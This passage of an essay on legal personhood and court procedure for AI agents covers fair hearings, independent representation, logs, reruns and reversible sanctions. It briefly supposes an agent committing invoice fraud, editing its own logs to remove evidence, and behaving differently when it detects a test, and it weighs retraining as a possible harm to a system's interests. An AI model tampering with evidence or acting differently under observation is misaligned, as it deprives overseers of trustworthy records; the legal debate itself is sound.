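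They expect a halfway status to be unstable, and give slave law as one example. Another is the legal status of women in Canada, who gained the federal vote in 1918 but were not considered "persons" eligible for the Senate until a court ruling in 1929.

These examples show that inconsistent laws can cause great injustice, but not that such laws soon collapse. Slavery lasted for more than two centuries in North America. A consistent slave code would have been just as evil, so inconsistency was not the main thing wrong with slavery. Legal systems also handle some partial statuses well, such as that of a newborn.

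Alexander and colleagues would answer that the newborn is a person by nature, and that legal persons such as New Zealand's river are really organisations of human beings. That is a good reply to a scheme in which a machine is held responsible with no human involved, but it is less convincing against O'Keefe and colleagues' scheme, in which the sanctions fall on people.

Their argument also cannot rest on coherence alone. They say they do not assume that future AI systems will be sentient. But if the law is to recognise a status that depends on what a system is, someone has to find out what the system is. People might want to marry a robot that feels nothing, but that would not make it a person in this sense.

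### A fair hearing

The people affected by an AI system's actions need it to have a fair hearing, even if it has no interests and so isn't owed one for its own sake. A mistaken ruling could remove a useful system and leave the harmful one running.

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. Applied to AI, the test suggests a quick procedure for pausing an agent and a careful one for destroying it.

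The court should notify the owner, the company that hosts the agent and the people who rely on it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that talks for decades to an AI trained on the diaries, messages and videos of its late matriarch. Deleting that system would hurt the family even if the system felt nothing. In urgent cases the court should first pause the agent and secure the evidence, then notify these parties and hold a hearing within days.

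Someone also has to represent the agent. Nobody represented Ooki DAO. The owner's lawyer would be a poor choice if the owner wanted to put all the blame on the agent. An independent lawyer, paid from registration fees, could challenge the evidence and might show that the owner had ordered the wrongdoing.

Much of that evidence would come from logs of the agent's instructions, messages and actions. Someone other than the agent should keep these logs, since an agent that can edit its own log could remove evidence against it. The 1906 ruling on companies is a sensible model, because an owner should not be able to withhold a log by arguing that it incriminates the agent.

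Both sides could also restore a saved copy of the system and run the same situation again, which is impossible with a human defendant. If an agent sent a false invoice in 90 of 100 reruns, the original invoice was probably not a fluke. If it did so in only one, the lawyers should look for something unusual in the original circumstances. The reruns would have to be realistic, because models can behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

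An appeal is useful only if there is still something to restore. The court should therefore use measures that it can reverse until the appeal is over:

| Measure | Can the court reverse it? | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent or narrowing its permissions | Yes | Good evidence of danger, with a hearing soon afterwards |
| Freezing its funds | Yes | A plausible claim against the agent or its owner |
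| Retraining it | Only if someone keeps the old version | A hearing with technical experts |
| Deleting every copy | No | A final judgment, after any appeal |

Keeping an old version need not be a great burden. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A court could order a developer to keep a sealed copy on the same terms and forbid the developer to run it.

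### If the system might have interests

If there is a real chance that the AI system can suffer or has other interests of its own, a court applying the *Mathews* test would have to weigh what the system itself could lose. The independent lawyer would have to protect the system as a client as well as check the evidence.

If AI systems could feel pleasure and pain, strict liability offences for them would become much harder to defend. Abbott and Sarch find these offences tolerable because an entity without interests does not need protection against undeserved punishment, and they accept that such feelings would change matters. Punishing AI systems to satisfy a victim's desire for revenge would become cruel. A status with duties but no protection would be uncomfortably close to the one the courts gave Amy.

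The law could protect AI systems without granting them full personhood. Animal cruelty laws restrict what owners may do to animals that the law classes as property. A legislature could similarly forbid pointless cruelty to AI systems and require a reason and a hearing before anyone destroyed one that might be sentient. Owners could still be liable for the harm their systems do.

Forrest would give AI the benefit of the doubt, with "the ethical tie" going to the AI. But Forrest defines sentience for AI as both solving new problems and being aware of oneself and one's place in the world, and a system could arguably do both without feeling anything. The presumption is reasonable for protections that take little effort, such as keeping a sealed copy, but it would be a poor reason to leave a dangerous agent running.

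Copies would raise a problem that human courts don't face. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and one of them commits fraud. A court can pause them all as a precaution if the copies have no interests. But if they do, punishing all 10,000 would be collective punishment, because only one committed the fraud. A short pause for an inspection would be easier to justify, as long as the court did not treat it as punishment.

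Alexander and colleagues point out that switching an AI system off for a long time may not violate any right it has to go on existing. If so, public safety would conflict less with the system's interests than it does with those of a human prisoner, who loses years of life. But a pause that nobody reviews amounts to deletion, so the court should set a date for deciding whether to switch the system back on.

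Retraining might be the more serious intrusion, although it looks mild if the system is only a machine. If the system's character is what has interests, changing that character enough could destroy what the law was trying to protect.
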